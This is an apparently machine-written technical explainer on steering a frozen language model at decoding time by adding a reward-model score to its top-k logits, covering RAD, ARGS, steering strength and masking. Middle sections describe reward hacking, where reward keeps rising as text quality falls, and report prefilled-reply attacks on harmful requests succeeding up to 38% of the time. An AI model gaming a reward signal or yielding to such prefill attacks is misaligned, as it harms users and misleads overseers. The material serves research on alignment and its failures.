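# Steering a frozen language model at decoding time with a preference score on its top-k tokens

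## How a language model picks its next token, and how fine-tuning changes the choice

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The more usual way to fit a model to people's preferences is fine-tuning, which trains the model further and so changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Decoding-time steering leaves the weights unchanged. It adds a second score, learned from people's preferences, to the most likely tokens, and the next token comes from this rescored list. Both methods change the probabilities of the next token.

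### From scores to a token

The raw score of a token is its logit. A typical vocabulary has 20,000 tokens or more, so each step produces that many logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i. Suppose the text so far is "The soup was", and pretend that the vocabulary has only four tokens:

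| Next token | Logit | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 | Top-k with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| hot | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| cold | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0 |
| awful | −1 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0 |

Greedy choice takes the token with the highest logit, so it always completes the soup sentence with "good". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "awful" about one time in thirty. Temperature divides every logit before the softmax, and values below 1 sharpen the distribution while values above 1 flatten it. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. This matters more with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens than with the four in this example, because a long tail of bad continuations, each very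 unlikely, can add up to a real chance of picking one. Liu, Sap and colleagues note in *DExperts* (2021) that fluent sampling commonly requires cutting off that tail.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all four logits in the table leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels in the division. Adding a number s to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against every other token by exp(s). The logit of "good" is 1 higher than that of "hot", so "good" is e, or about 2.7, times as likely. Adding 1 to the logit of "hot" would make the two equally likely. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant shared by the whole list, which is why some papers use logits in their formulas and others use log-probabilities to equivalent effect.

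After picking a token, the model appends it to the text and computes new logits. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

### From comparisons to a reward

Training on next-token prediction teaches a model to continue text plausibly, which is a different skill from answering well. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had no training beyond next-token prediction, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling deadline and the numbering of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, whose further training included preference training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

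The signal for preference training usually comes from comparisons. The model writes two responses to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. People find this easier than writing an ideal response themselves, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). To get from such marks to a number, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap:

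P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

This is a softmax over two items. A response whose reward is higher by 1 should be preferred 73% of the time, the same split as between "good" and "hot" in the last column of the table.

A reward model is a neural network that learns to produce r. Developers often start from the language model itself and add a layer that outputs a single number in place of a list of logits. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over the comparisons:

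loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, other response))

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. The larger loss leads to a larger correction to the network. According to Lambert, the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, was trained on 33,000 prompts.

The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine the absolute level of the reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt would fit the data equally well. People also compared only finished responses, so a reward model trained this way has not been trained to score unfinished ones, which is awkward for any method that needs a score at every token.

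### What fine-tuning aims at

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move would be to train the language model for the highest reward it can get. That goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it learned from, and because a model that chases reward alone tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. So the standard objective has a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write p for the base model's distribution over whole responses and q for the fine-tuned model's. In the form that Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, give it, fine-tuning looks for the q that maximises

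(average reward of responses drawn from q) − (1/β) · KL(q ‖ p)

The second term contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution q is from p. It is the average of log(q(y | x) / p(y | x)) over responses drawn from q, and it is zero only when q and p are identical. A larger β gives this term less weight relative to the reward. Lambert and Rafailov and colleagues write β where this formula has 1/β, so a larger β in their notation keeps the model closer to its starting point.

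The objective has an exact solution:

q⋆(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The reward-tilted distribution q⋆ multiplies the base model's probability for each response by the exponential of β times that response's reward, then divides by the constant Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. Written in terms of q⋆, the objective becomes (1/β) · log Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(q ‖ q⋆). The first term does not depend on q, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when q = q⋆, so q⋆ maximizes the objective.

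A toy case with three possible responses gives a feel for the trade:

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The average reward rises from 0.50 to 1.06 to 1.59, while the KL divergence from the base model rises from 0 to 0.30 to 1.06. The second step adds slightly less reward than the first but about two and a half times as much divergence. Because the tilt multiplies the base model's probabilities, a response that the base model gives zero probability stays at zero however high its reward.

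We can write down q⋆ exactly, but we can't compute it directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸⁶ responses of just twenty tokens, too many to score. Fine-tuning methods approximate q⋆ without computing that sum.

### What PPO, DPO and LoRA do to the weights

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a model by trial and error. The model writes a batch of responses, and the reward model scores them, with the KL penalty subtracted from each score. A few gradient steps then adjust the weights so that tokens from better-than-expected responses become more likely and tokens from the others become less likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) added a clip that discourages large changes in any one round. Once a choice's probability has moved by a set fraction, such as 20%,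 in the rewarded direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the method averaged 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 without any clip or penalty.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets rid of both the separate reward model and the trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues turned the closed form around to express the reward through the two distributions:

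r(x, y) = (1/β) · log(q⋆(y | x) / p(y | x)) + (1/β) · log Z(x)

The term with Z is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, leaving only probabilities that the two models can compute. Training then becomes ordinary supervised learning on the collected pairs. Each step changes the weights to raise the preferred response's probability and lower the other's, and the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order influence the change most.

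LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way to store the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. It works with any training objective, including DPO and PPO. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W + BA. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, a full update has 151 million numbers, and a LoRA update of rank 4 has about 98,000. In the paper's GPT-3 experiments, the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, one can add BA to W and store the result as a single matrix, so the model runs exactly as fast as before. LoRA freezes the original matrices only during training. The model that writes the text has different effective weights, and changing them requires access to the model's internals.

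### Correcting the logits instead

All of this training has one visible effect at the moment of writing: for a given text so far, the logits come out different. Preference fine-tuning might make "awful" a less likely word for the soup by adjusting billions of weights a little. The alternative is to let the frozen base model compute its usual logits and then subtract something from the logit of "awful" directly. Each candidate token gets

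corrected logit = base logit + β · steering score

and greedy choice or sampling proceeds from there as usual. Whether many such local corrections add up to the reward-tilted distribution over whole responses is a separate question, but the practical appeal is plain enough. Rashid and colleagues point out that the model supplying the score can be much smaller than the one doing the writing, and that people can reuse it with different base models, whereas DPO has to run again for every model that someone wants to improve. Wu (2025), in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, files PPO and DPO under training-based uses of reward and this family, reward-guided decoding, under training-free ones. The label is a little generous, since somebody still has to train the reward model.

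Steering at decoding time predates the popularity of preference training, and it began with simpler targets such as topic, sentiment and toxicity. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), used a small attribute classifier to adjust the model's hidden activations rather than its logits, which was slow because it took 3 to 10 gradient updates before every token. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, cut the time per token from 3.1 seconds to about 0.1. They had a small language model score all possible next tokens at once by comparing how likely each would be in text with the desired attribute and in text with the opposite one. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier to predict from unfinished text whether the finished text would have the attribute, and applied it to the base model's 200 likeliest tokens. Their system completed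 couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets in correct metre and rhyme 44% of the time, against 21% for a fine-tuned version of the same model. In *DExperts*, Liu and colleagues took two other models, one fine-tuned on inoffensive comments and one on toxic ones, and added the scaled difference between their logits to the base model's. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 52% to 13%. From 2023 the score increasingly came from a reward model, first in Deng and Raffel's RAD and then in Khanov and colleagues' ARGS, which trained its reward model on human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. The methods listed in *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) include Amulet, which adapts each token choice to an individual user's preferences.

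Several other techniques also leave the weights unchanged. Prompting changes the text that the model reads, so it shifts the logits only as far as the model responds to the instruction. Best-of-N sampling generates N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. This lets the reward model score finished text, as it did in training, but it requires generating N full responses for every one delivered, and the result can be no better than the best of the N. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) treats best-of-N as the sequence-level counterpart of token-level guidance. Adding vectors to a model's inner layers changes the computation before the logits are computed, as PPLM's gradient updates did, so it requires access to activations, which a provider offering only output probabilities does not expose.

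## Adding a preference score to the logits, and setting its strength

Steering adds β · s(v) to the base logit of each candidate token v, where s(v) is the token's steering score and β is the strength. At β = 0 the base model writes as it would unaided. Since exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b), putting the new logits through the softmax amounts to reweighting the base model's probabilities p(v):

qᵦ(v) = p(v) · exp(β · s(v)) / Z, where Z = Σᵤ p(u) · exp(β · s(u))

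Each token's multiplier is exp(β · s(v)), and Z is the average multiplier under the base model. A token gains probability only if its multiplier is above that average, so a token with a positive score can become less likely. As with logits, only the differences between scores have any effect.

### A four-token example

Take a vocabulary of four tokens with scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, where the base model's favourites happen to be the ones that people like least:

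| β | A (score 0) | B (score 1) | C (score 2) | D (score 3) | Average score | KL from base | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.75 | 0 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.304 | 0.251 | 0.138 | 1.22 | 0.12 | A |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.76 | 0.53 | C |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.264 | 0.649 | 2.55 | 1.65 | D |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.946 | 2.94 | 2.72 | D |

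At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and Z is 3.43. B has a positive score, but its multiplier is below Z, so its probability falls from 0.300 to 0.238. D becomes almost six times as likely. The average score rises from 0.75 to 1.76, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.53 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural).

Greedy decoding switches from one token to another when β exceeds the difference in their base logits divided by the difference in their scores. It switches from A to B at β = 0.51, from B to C at 0.69 and from C to D at 1.10. Between these values, raising β doesn't change the greedy output. Under sampling, every token's probability changes gradually with β. The greedy switches matter more in a long response than in this example, because each switch changes the text that all later tokens are conditioned on.

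As β increases, the probabilities of B and C rise and then fall. The logarithm of qᵦ(v) changes with β at a rate equal to s(v) minus the current average score, so a token's probability rises only while its score is above the average. The average passes 1 at β = 0.28, where B peaks, and 2 at β = 1.23, where C peaks. D has the top score, so its probability keeps rising. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved much the same pattern for activation steering, which adds a multiple of a fixed vector to a model's hidden state. Their result carries over because their simplified model has only a linear map between the hidden state and the logits, so the logits change in proportion to the strength, as they do here. In a full transformer, a vector added at a middle layer passes through nonlinear layers, and this proportionality is lost.

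### The best trade for a single step

Plenty of other formulas would also favour high-scoring tokens. The reason to use an exponential is that no other distribution gets a higher average score for the same KL divergence from the base model. For a single step, write the trade as

(average score under q) − (1/β) · KL(q ‖ p)

which is the fine-tuning objective shrunk from a whole response to one token. The argument that singles out the reward-tilted distribution for whole responses works here too, so the steered distribution qᵦ is the unique best choice. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give this solution for a decoding step in which the score is the expected reward of the finished response.

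In the example at β = 1, the steered distribution has a value of 1.76 − 0.53 = 1.23, compared with 0.75 for the unchanged base model. Always choosing D has a value of 3 − 3.00, or almost zero, because putting all the probability on a token that the base model gave 5% carries a penalty of log(20) nats. Greedy choice maximises s(v) + (1/β) · log p(v), which is the value of the same trade-off when q must put all its probability on one token.

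The formula for qᵦ also determines how much the average score rises per nat of KL divergence. A small increase in β raises the average score by that increase times the variance of the scores under qᵦ, and raises the KL divergence by β times as much. Each additional nat therefore adds about 1/β points, so the return shrinks as β grows. Raising β from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.47 points for 0.12 nats, going from 1 to 2 adds 0.78 points for 1.12 nats, and going from 2 to 4 adds 0.40 points for 1.06 nats.

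The analysis above covers a single decoding step. The KL divergence over a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so 0.53 nats at each of 128 tokens would total about 68 nats. The analysis also takes the scores as given, so it doesn't rule out a high-scoring token leading to a bad continuation.

### RAD and ARGS, the first plain versions

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) presented RAD, which computes next-token probabilities as softmax(z + βρ), where z holds the base model's k largest logits and ρ holds the rewards for the k texts that those tokens would produce. A small, separate reward model gives each text a reward between 0 and 1. It was trained on text labelled with the amount of some attribute, such as toxicity, whereas later methods used comparisons. Deng and Raffel steered GPT-2 Large with a reward model built on the much smaller GPT-2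 Small and sampled 25 continuations of each prompt. The toxicity of the worst continuation, averaged over prompts, was lower with RAD than with any other method tested, including several that retrained the language model. Raising β lowered toxicity further but made the text less fluent, as measured by the probability a larger GPT-2 assigned to it.

ARGS is short for "alignment as reward-guided search". Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, write the strength as w. Their procedure repeats five steps until the text has the desired number of tokens:

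1. The base model computes its output for the next token, and the k likeliest tokens become the candidates.
2. For each candidate, the reward model scores the prompt and the text so far with that candidate appended.
3. The procedure multiplies this reward by w and adds it to the base model's output for the candidate.
4. The greedy version takes the candidate with the highest sum. The sampling version divides all k sums by a temperature and draws from their softmax.
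5. The chosen token joins the text.

In the sampling version, temperature divides the weighted preference score along with the logits, so it also changes the strength of the steering. At the paper's settings of w = 1.5 and temperature 0.7, a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two tokens by exp(1.5/0.7), or about 8.5, compared with about 4.5 at temperature 1. Temperature doesn't affect greedy selection, which got a higher average reward in the paper than sampling did (6.87 against 6.56). Sampling produced more varied text, scoring 0.772 against 0.670 on a measure of how rarely phrases recur.

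The additive rule has barely changed since. *SyRuP* (2026), a method for making models follow the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), adds two terms to each candidate token's logit, a learned reward and a measure of how far the system prompt moves that logit compared with a neutral prompt. Each term has its own strength, and setting both to zero gives ordinary greedy decoding.

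### Why a value of β means nothing on its own

Multiplying every score by 3 and dividing β by 3 leaves every product β · s(v), and so the steered distribution, unchanged. The same β can therefore steer weakly with one reward model and strongly with another. The strength of steering depends on β times the spread of scores among the candidates. RAD's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so β = 1.5 can multiply the odds between two tokens by at most exp(1.5), or about 4.5. With scores from 0 to 3, as in the four-token example, the same β can multiply the odds by up to exp(4.5), or about 90. ARGS puts no limit on its rewards, so a given β sets no such maximum.

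Bradley-Terry training suggests a natural unit for the scores. If they are true Bradley-Terry rewards, a gap of 1 means that people prefer one option to the other with odds of 2.7 to 1, and steering at β = 1 multiplies the base model's odds of choosing the preferred option over the other by 2.7. But this unit is defined for finished responses and need not hold for half-written text.

In a two-response example from Wang and colleagues, rescaling the scores has the same effect as changing the steering strength β. A base model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%, and the user's scores for them are 1 and 2. Steering at β = 1 raises the neutral answer only to 23%. Replacing the scores with 0 and 3 raises it to 69%, but so does keeping the original scores and setting β to 3, because with only two responses, tripling the gap between the scores is equivalent to tripling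 β. Wang and colleagues present the increase as the benefit of reshaping the reward, but reshaping does something that β cannot only when there are three or more options and it changes the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores.

One way to give β a stable meaning is to normalise the scores first, for instance by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. But when all the candidates score nearly alike, the division magnifies differences that may be noise. Wang and colleagues tested this normalisation with ARGS on Llama3-8B-Instruct. Average reward was −0.24 without steering, 1.87 with the raw scores and 0.37 with the standardised ones. They had tuned β on the raw scores and kept it fixed, so part of the gap between the raw and standardised results may be because the same β steered the model less strongly after standardisation.

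### The strength sweep in ARGS

Khanov and colleagues ran their main experiments on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons between assistant replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred replies for one epoch, so the frozen model had already been trained on some preference data. They then trained a reward model from this fine-tuned model, and it matched the human choice on 74.58% of held-out pairs. They generated replies of up to 128 tokens at a range of strengths and measured average reward, variety of wording, and coherence, defined as the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the reply.

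Steering raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. As strength increased, the reward rose and then fell. Coherence held up at strengths of 0.5 and 1 but dropped when the strength became too large. Changing k from 10 to 40 made little difference. The remaining experiments used a strength of 1.5 for LLaMA-7B and 2 for the OPT models, based on average reward on validation data.

The 19.56% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same reward model both steered and scored the replies. As an outside check, GPT-4 compared replies to 300 prompts. It rated the steered reply at least as good as the greedy one 64.33% of the time, and at least as good as one from ordinary top-k sampling 54.33% of the time. Both figures count ties as successes, so the second is weak evidence of any advantage.

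In a single step, the average score cannot fall as β grows, because its rate of change is a variance, which is never negative. The decline at high strength must therefore come from the effect of earlier steps on later ones. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high strength favours short-term reward at the expense of the reply as a whole. Each strongly steered token becomes part of the text that the base model must continue, and after enough of them even the best available candidate may be poor.

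A result from outside preference steering fits this account. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) takes models that run the same layers several times and pushes their logits away from those of a weaker reference. In scoring multiple-choice answers, where no steered token feeds into the next step, accuracy peaked near a strength of 0.5. In free generation, the useful range was only 0.2 to 0.3, and accuracy fell steeply above it because early shifts compounded.

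### When the score rises and the text gets worse

Wang and colleagues use "over-steering" for when the reward itself falls, as it did in the ARGS sweep. They reserve "reward hacking" for a failure that is harder to notice, in which the reward keeps rising while text quality declines.

Within a single step, raising β too far can lower the average true value even as the average score keeps rising. Suppose the scores in the four-token example are right about A, B and C, but the reward model gives D a score of 3 when its true value is 0. As β goes through 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, the average score climbs from 0.75 to 2.94, as before, while the average true value goes through 0.60, 0.81, 0.88, 0.60 and 0.11. Greedy choice picks C, the token with the highest true value, when β is between 0.69 and 1.10. Above 1.10 it switches to D, and the true value drops from 2 to 0.

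The rate at which the average true value changes with β is the covariance between true value and score under the steered distribution. Increasing β therefore raises the average true value as long as the two are positively correlated among the tokens that the steered model is likely to choose. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens, which will include any that the reward model badly overrates. The harm comes from errors that favour particular tokens or phrasings, since an error shared equally by all candidates has no effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about best-of-n sampling, where a reward that is off by a constant still ranks every output correctly.

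*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four shapes the true-value curve can take: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. In the rise-and-fall case, the paper uses "hacking threshold" for the setting beyond which true reward drops. The paper studies methods that choose among complete responses, not token-by-token steering, but it also uses the reward-tilted distribution as its reference point.

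The clearest evidence on token-level steering comes from a new sweep of ARGS by Wang and colleagues, with Qwen3-8B as the base model and greedy token selection on HH-RLHF prompts. They set the strength β to 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 and had GPT-4 compare 300 of the steered replies with unsteered ones. They found no sign of reward hacking at 0.5. At higher strengths the average reward rose, but GPT-4 preferred the unsteered reply more than 60% of the time. A developer who chose β by average reward, as in the original ARGS experiments, would have set it too high.

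GPT-4's ratings only approximate human judgement, so a test with known answers is a useful check. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, ran best-of-N sampling on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. As N rose from 2 to 48, the reward of the selected answers kept rising while their accuracy peaked and then fell. The same problem was more obvious in *TESS 2* (2025), a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage over many rounds instead of writing it token by token. Gradients from a reward model guided each round. A guidance weight of 0.25 added 3 points on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. Much larger weights produced text made up mostly of dashes, which the reward model still scored highly.

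Activation steering has a similar trade-off, but only part of its explanation applies here. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's preference for a target concept, measured in log-odds, grows in proportion to the steering strength and then flattens. The model's ability to produce a coherent, relevant answer is best near zero strength and declines as the strength moves away from zero. They attribute this decline to hidden states leaving the region where the model works reliably. Adding β · s(v) directly to the logits instead makes the log-odds between two tokens at a given step grow in proportion to β without flattening. Logit steering also doesn't edit the hidden states, and can disturb them only through the text already chosen.

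### Limiting the scores

The effect depends on β times the spread of scores, so capping the scores also limits it. If all scores lie between 0 and B, the multipliers lie between 1 and exp(βB), and Z is at least 1. No token can then become more than exp(βB) times as likely as before, and the KL divergence of a step cannot exceed βB. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of this form for whole responses.

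Their ARGS sweep included versions that capped each per-token reward at 5 or at 2. Both got lower rewards than the uncapped version but better ratings from GPT-4 at high strength. With the cap at 2, reward hacking did not appear at any strength in the sweep.

A cap erases the differences between scores above it. Capping the four-token scores at 1 gives B, C and D the same score. As β grows, greedy choice then moves no further than B, and sampling settles at 60% B, 30% C and 10% D, the base model's own proportions among the three. This helps if D's high score was a mistake, but if the score was right, the cap discards most of the information in the reward model's scores.

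Wang and colleagues therefore propose reshaping the scores around a threshold. In the pure form, every option above the threshold gets the maximum score B and every option below it gets 0. They search for the threshold that equals the average true score of the model steered with it. For their experiments, they smoothed the step into an S-curve. Applied to ARGS, this raised average reward over the unmodified scores in all four combinations of model and dataset, for example from 3.26 to 3.40 with Qwen3-8B on questions from Reddit. Across ARGS and a second decoding method, GPT-4 rated the reshaped version at least as good as the original about 67% of the time.

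The threshold rule is optimal for a fixed β and a fixed cap, but it is not necessarily the best use of the scores. In the four-token example with β = 1 and a cap of B = 3, the threshold falls between the scores of tokens B and C. The average score becomes 1.94, with a divergence of 0.93 nats from the frozen model. Keeping the original scores and raising β to 1.35 gives an average of 2.11 at the same divergence. When the scores are accurate, raising β is therefore the more efficient way to increase the average score. The reshaped scores do better in practice, plausibly because they limit how much any single overrated token can gain.

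Neither limit makes up for bad scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that weakening the optimisation cannot fix an unreliable reward and that reshaping the reward cannot protect it from overly aggressive optimisation, so a system needs limits on both. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B at β = 1 and graded its AlpacaEval answers with a reward model not used in the steering. The unsteered model scored 1.81 and ARGS scored −9.57. At the same β, a score they had trained specifically for unfinished text raised the result to 5.53.

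### Choosing β, and varying it from token to token

People usually choose the strength by trying several values on validation prompts. The Qwen3-8B sweep shows that the results must be graded by something other than the steering score. For each combination of model and dataset, Wang and colleagues picked the strength that performed best before over-steering or reward hacking set in. HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, does a similar search systematically for best-of-n and related methods. It takes a sample of responses with both the reward model's score and the true reward, and looks for the setting at which true reward peaks. Obtaining the true rewards is the most demanding part.

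Hu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation*, calculate a strength instead of searching for one. Their steering signal comes from the difference between a model and a briefly fine-tuned copy of it, and they have labelled answers to aim at. They ask which strength brings the steered distribution closest to the correct token, and approximate the answer with one Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature at zero strength. For the additive rule, that step is

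β ≈ (score of the correct token − average score) / (variance of the scores)

with the average and variance taken under the base model. If C is the correct token in the four-token example, the formula gives 1.59, and the exact answer is 1.23, the strength at which C peaks. If B is correct it gives 0.32 against an exact 0.28. If A is correct it gives −0.95, which would mean steering the other way. The authors compute the value for each token of their labelled data and average the results into one constant per task. The method transfers awkwardly to preferences, because a comparison between two responses doesn't say which token was correct at any given step. The closest substitute would be to treat every token of the preferred response as correct.

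The spread between −0.95 and 1.59 within a single example is also an argument against using one constant everywhere. Taimeskhanov and colleagues argue from theory that the strength should adapt to the context, because the strength at which a token's probability peaks shifts with it. The threshold method of Wang and colleagues adapts the strength indirectly, since a threshold that varies by prompt acts like a different strength for each.

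Other work varies the strength within a response, mostly according to the base model's uncertainty. Hu, Zhang and colleagues apply the additive rule only where the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, exceeds a threshold, so β is in effect zero everywhere else. The best threshold was close to 1.0 across model families and tasks. The four-token distribution has an entropy of 1.14, so the rule would apply to it. A step with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of only 0.17 and would not be steered. Without the threshold, a score gap of 5 at β = 1 would overturn even that near-certain choice under greedy decoding.

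In the experiments, steering between 20% and 80% of tokens usually gave the best results. When every token was steered, raising β sometimes made answers much worse, as it did for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval. With the gate, the models could use a higher β and do better. Choosing the tokens at random didn't work, so the benefit comes from which tokens are steered as well as from steering fewer of them.

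*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* uses a gradual version. It adjusts the strength at each token according to the gap between the two highest probabilities, applying the full strength when they are close and reducing it toward zero as the gap widens. With this adjustment, accuracy stayed above the unguided level for maximum strengths from 0.5 to 1.0, a range in which a fixed strength overshot.

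Steering too few tokens also has a drawback. Lin and Zhang also wait for high entropy, but they insert a token chosen with the reward model's gradients instead of adding to the logits. They tested this on 100 harmful requests in which an attacker had already written the opening of the model's reply. With an entropy threshold of 1.5, insertions made up 9.7% of tokens and 26% of the attacks succeeded. Raising the threshold to 2.0 reduced insertions to 6.3% of tokens, and 38% of the attacks succeeded.

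Entropy is a rough guide to which tokens matter, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A model can assign a very high probability to a token that has large consequences later. If it assigns 97% probability to opening its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure", an entropy gate will skip that token, even though it most needs correcting.

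## Restricting the correction to the top-k tokens

The formula for qᵦ corrects every token in the vocabulary. In practice, systems correct only the k most likely tokens under the base model at each step, with k usually between 10 and 50. *SyRuP* gives the two usual reasons for this restriction: it avoids computing a reward for the whole vocabulary, and it confines steering to tokens that are already plausible.

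### Cost and unreliable scores

How much computation the restriction saves depends on where the scores come from. RAD and ARGS run a reward model once for every candidate. Deng and Raffel estimate that scoring 20 candidates with GPT-2 Small takes 3.4 billion operations per step, 2.4 times what the base model, GPT-2 Large, uses to produce its logits. At that rate, scoring GPT-2's entire vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens would take about 6,000 times as much computation as running the base model.

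Other methods score all tokens in a single pass through a network, so restricting the correction to the top-k tokens saves very little computation. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, steer toward an individual user's writing style and cite efficiency as their reason for the restriction. Each score takes 128 multiplications. Scoring the entire vocabulary of their base model, Qwen3-8B, which has about 150,000 tokens, would therefore take about 19 million multiplications, compared with roughly 8 billion for the model itself. For a method like this, the reliability of the scores is a better reason to correct only the top-k tokens.

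Reward models learn from responses that a person or a model wrote, so their training data includes few texts with implausible tokens. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* describes the problem this causes when the score is the logarithm of the ratio between a token's probability after preference fine-tuning and its probability before. If fine-tuning on a small dataset moves a token from 0.00001 to 0.0005, the ratio is 50 and the score is 3.9. A token that goes from 0.60 to 0.75 scores only 0.2. Words that a sentence needs for its grammar tend to have high probabilities both before and after fine-tuning, so they score close to zero. Choosing tokens by the ratio alone typically produces degenerate text.

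The additive rule is less vulnerable to high scores on implausible tokens because it keeps the base logit. With base probabilities of 0.60 and 0.00001 and the scores above, greedy decoding picks the implausible token only once β reaches about 3. Sampling is more vulnerable because there are many implausible tokens, each with a small chance of being drawn. Suppose these tokens share 1% of the base probability and their scores are normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while every plausible token scores 0. The average of exp(β · s) over this noise is exp(β²/2), so the noise raises the implausible tokens' total weight instead of canceling out. The chance of drawing one rises to 1.6% at β = 1, 7% at β = 2 and 19% at β = 2.5. At 7% per step, a 128-token reply would contain about nine implausible tokens.

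### Masked and unmasked top-k

A description such as "the method corrects the top-k tokens" fits two different rules. RAD, ARGS and SyRuP use masked top-k, in which the next token must come from the top-k set:

q(v) = p(v) · exp(β · s(v)) / Z if v is in the top-k set, and 0 otherwise

Here the normalizer Z sums over only the top-k set. Song and colleagues instead use unmasked top-k, in which tokens outside the set keep their base logits and the softmax runs over the whole vocabulary. This is equivalent to giving every token outside the set a preference score of 0.

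In the four-token example, token D falls outside the top-k set when k = 3, although people like it best. The table compares the rules at β = 1, first with the original scores and then after subtracting 4 from the scores of A, B and C. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Token | Base | Score | All four corrected | Masked | Unmasked | Masked, scores lowered by 4 | Unmasked, scores lowered by 4 |
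|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0 | 0.146 | 0.206 | 0.202 | 0.206 | 0.097 |
| B | 0.300 | 1 | 0.238 | 0.336 | 0.330 | 0.336 | 0.158 |
| C | 0.150 | 2 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.448 | 0.457 | 0.215 |
| D | 0.050 | 3 | 0.293 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.530 |

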